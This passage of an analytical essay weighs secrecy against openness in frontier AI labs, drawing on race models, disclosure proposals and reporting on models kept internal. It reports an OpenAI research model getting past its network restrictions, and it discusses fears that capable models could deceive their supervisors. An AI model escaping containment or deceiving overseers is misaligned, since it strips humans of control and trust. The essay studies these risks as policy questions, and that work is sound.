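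In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, teams compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead almost decides the race, so sharing information about capabilities usually lowers the risk. To illustrate how ignorance about a rival can fuel a race, they quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, they warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

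Rivals who learn that they are behind may take more risks instead of giving up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players became more likely to choose unsafe development when it offered a way to recover from a disadvantage, or after a competitor had acted unsafely. These findings came from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only a hint about how companies would behave. The response may also depend on how hostile rivals are. In a model from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This gives the leader a reason to hide methods that would help such a rival catch up, but no reason to hide its lead.

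To use its lead for safety, a lab also has to know that it has one. A commenter on *nuclear espionage and ai governance*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that restricting information about the state of the race undermines this. If every lab hid its best system, the leader might keep rushing because it wrongly believed a rival was close behind. Yudkowsky's careful project could have its two-year lead and still not slow down, for the same reason.

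*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that secrecy also makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. In its model, two firms choose how fast to improve their systems, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. If the better system gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. They can agree to go no faster than safety research, and each can threaten to race if the other cheats.

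Suppose two firms agree to do safety research, which slows their progress to a fraction g of full speed. A firm that breaks the agreement and hides its progress for a time L can gain a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds. If g is one half, six months of secrecy gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The length of this lag matters most when the risk of disaster is moderate, because the agreement then survives only if the lag is short. If the risk is low enough, the firms race even when they can see each other's progress clearly, and if it is high enough, they can hold back however long the lag. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator such as METR reveal their internal progress.

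An earlier model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) complicates this. In that model, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the decision after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms only partly trust each other, a somewhat shorter delay can also do harm, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes attractive again only when the delay is shorter still.

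### Weights, methods and capability

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle once we ask which secret a lab wants to keep.

| What the lab hides | Danger it reduces | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone runs the model without its safeguards | The chance to study the model's inner workings, though they can still test it on the lab's machines |
| Methods | A careless rival builds its own version | The chance to judge whether the design is dangerous |
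| Capability | Rivals speed up because they learn they are behind | The chance to prepare, object or agree on limits |

Yudkowsky's case is mostly about code and the insights needed to rebuild it, that is, weights and methods. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and why their makers think they are safe, but he doesn't want terrorists to get the weights. The two could agree on much of this.

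It would be hard to agree on how much a lab should disclose about its methods. GPT-6 Astra's design was commercially valuable, but OpenAI also acknowledged that people could monitor less of the model's reasoning than before. A lab can't fully explain a risk like that without revealing something about how the model works. Publishing capability scores reveals less, although a rival could still learn from them that an expensive approach worked.

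### Publishing the safety case

Kokotajlo proposes that chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies and governments support this promise with reporting rules. Once a lab's systems passed a set score, it would publish its best internal results on all the important measures of capability. It would also publish and keep up to date a safety case, a document arguing that the system doesn't endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking for approval.

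Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the lab still uses internally, so that they could look for misalignment and use the models for safety research. He estimates that all these measures together would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. A small group would still make the decisions, but would have heard from a much wider range of people.

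If the lab gave 10,000 researchers access to the model, it could not expect to hide what the model can do. At an illustrative rate of three leaks per thousand people a year, those researchers would produce about 15 leaks in six months. The lab could still protect the weights, because the researchers would send requests to its machines and receive only answers.

Some researchers might use the model to help a competitor or to design a weapon. Safety researchers often need versions without the usual refusals, and their legitimate tests can look like misuse. A commenter on the essay suggested having AI monitor researchers' conversations with the model and having people check about 0.1% of them. If 10,000 researchers each had 20 conversations a day, people would check about 200 a day. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner with less secrecy, but thinks labs and governments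 will exaggerate the harm, since China would probably know most of it already.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes internal checks for a closed project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, or dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.

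A private lab could copy some of these checks while telling very few extra people. A board that the chief executive couldn't dismiss would be harder to copy. Reviewers inside the project would also depend on it for their information, and perhaps for their careers, so they would be a weaker check than outside critics.

Partial openness could also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return for the leader's other technical discoveries. A lab that denied having anything to share couldn't offer such a deal.

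### Models too dangerous to release

In November 2026, Mills reported on a debate over whether Anthropic and OpenAI should keep their strongest models internal. Some insiders thought the control problem was solvable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and competitors from training on its answers, but it doesn't stop the model from misbehaving inside the lab. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

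According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because an internal research model had got past its network restrictions. OpenAI now requires its training environments for frontier models to stay isolated from the internet and assesses safety risks at different stages of development.

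A lab can keep a model internal without keeping it secret. It can announce that it has a model it considers too dangerous to sell, describe what the model can do, and invite examiners in. But if it became normal for labs to keep their best models internal, outsiders would lose one of their best clues to a lab's progress, because a year without a better release would no longer suggest that the lab had either failed or was hiding something.

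Under the compromise that Mills reported, outsiders would get only specialised products built on such models. This would spread some of the benefits but allow little scrutiny of the models themselves. For example, a mathematician could check a proof without learning whether the model that wrote it would deceive its supervisors.

OpenAI has also tried using disclosure to slow the race. When Pachocki published the company's internal training scores in November, he proposed common limits for the industry. Labs would exceed them only if they understood their models' behaviour well enough, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Altman presented the scores as transparency that could help the field agree. Axios had reported in September that AI executives increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the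 race on their own. A limit on capability would be hard to enforce if labs could hide how capable their systems were.

### What would settle the dispute

Suppose an AGI project ends in disaster if its builders miss a fatal flaw, with probability f, or if a careless rival builds a dangerous system, with probability r. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − f)(1 − r).

The numbers below are invented, but they show how two people could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

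| Assumption about openness | Risk if secret | Risk if open |
|---|---|---|
| It helps rivals a lot and barely improves safety (f falls from 30% to 25%, r rises from 10% to 60%) | 37% | 70% |
| It improves safety a lot and barely helps rivals (f falls from 30% to 10%, r rises from 25% to 30%) | 48% | 37% |

Researchers could measure some of the factors behind these numbers, such as how much outside review helps. A lab could plant several hidden flaws in a model, then compare how many a team of 30 insiders found with how many a thousand outside researchers found through monitored access. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but if the outsiders found no more than the insiders, Kokotajlo's case for wider access would be much weaker.

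An auditor with access to other labs' records could use Pachocki's publication to test how rivals respond to news about capability. The auditor could check whether the labs moved more computing power into pretraining in the following months, and whether their staff cited OpenAI's scores as the reason. If the labs carried on as planned, that would support Kokotajlo's belief that they were already going as fast as they could.

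Researchers could test Yudkowsky's 10% estimate on an old method, such as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. One team would try to rebuild it from what the public knew before its release, and another would also get a short account of the main ideas. It may be difficult to find team members who don't already know how the method works. If the second team needed a tenth of the first team's labour, a leak of ideas alone would be almost as dangerous as he feared. If it needed half, his careless team of 200 would take two and a half years instead of six months, and the careful project might have time to finish.
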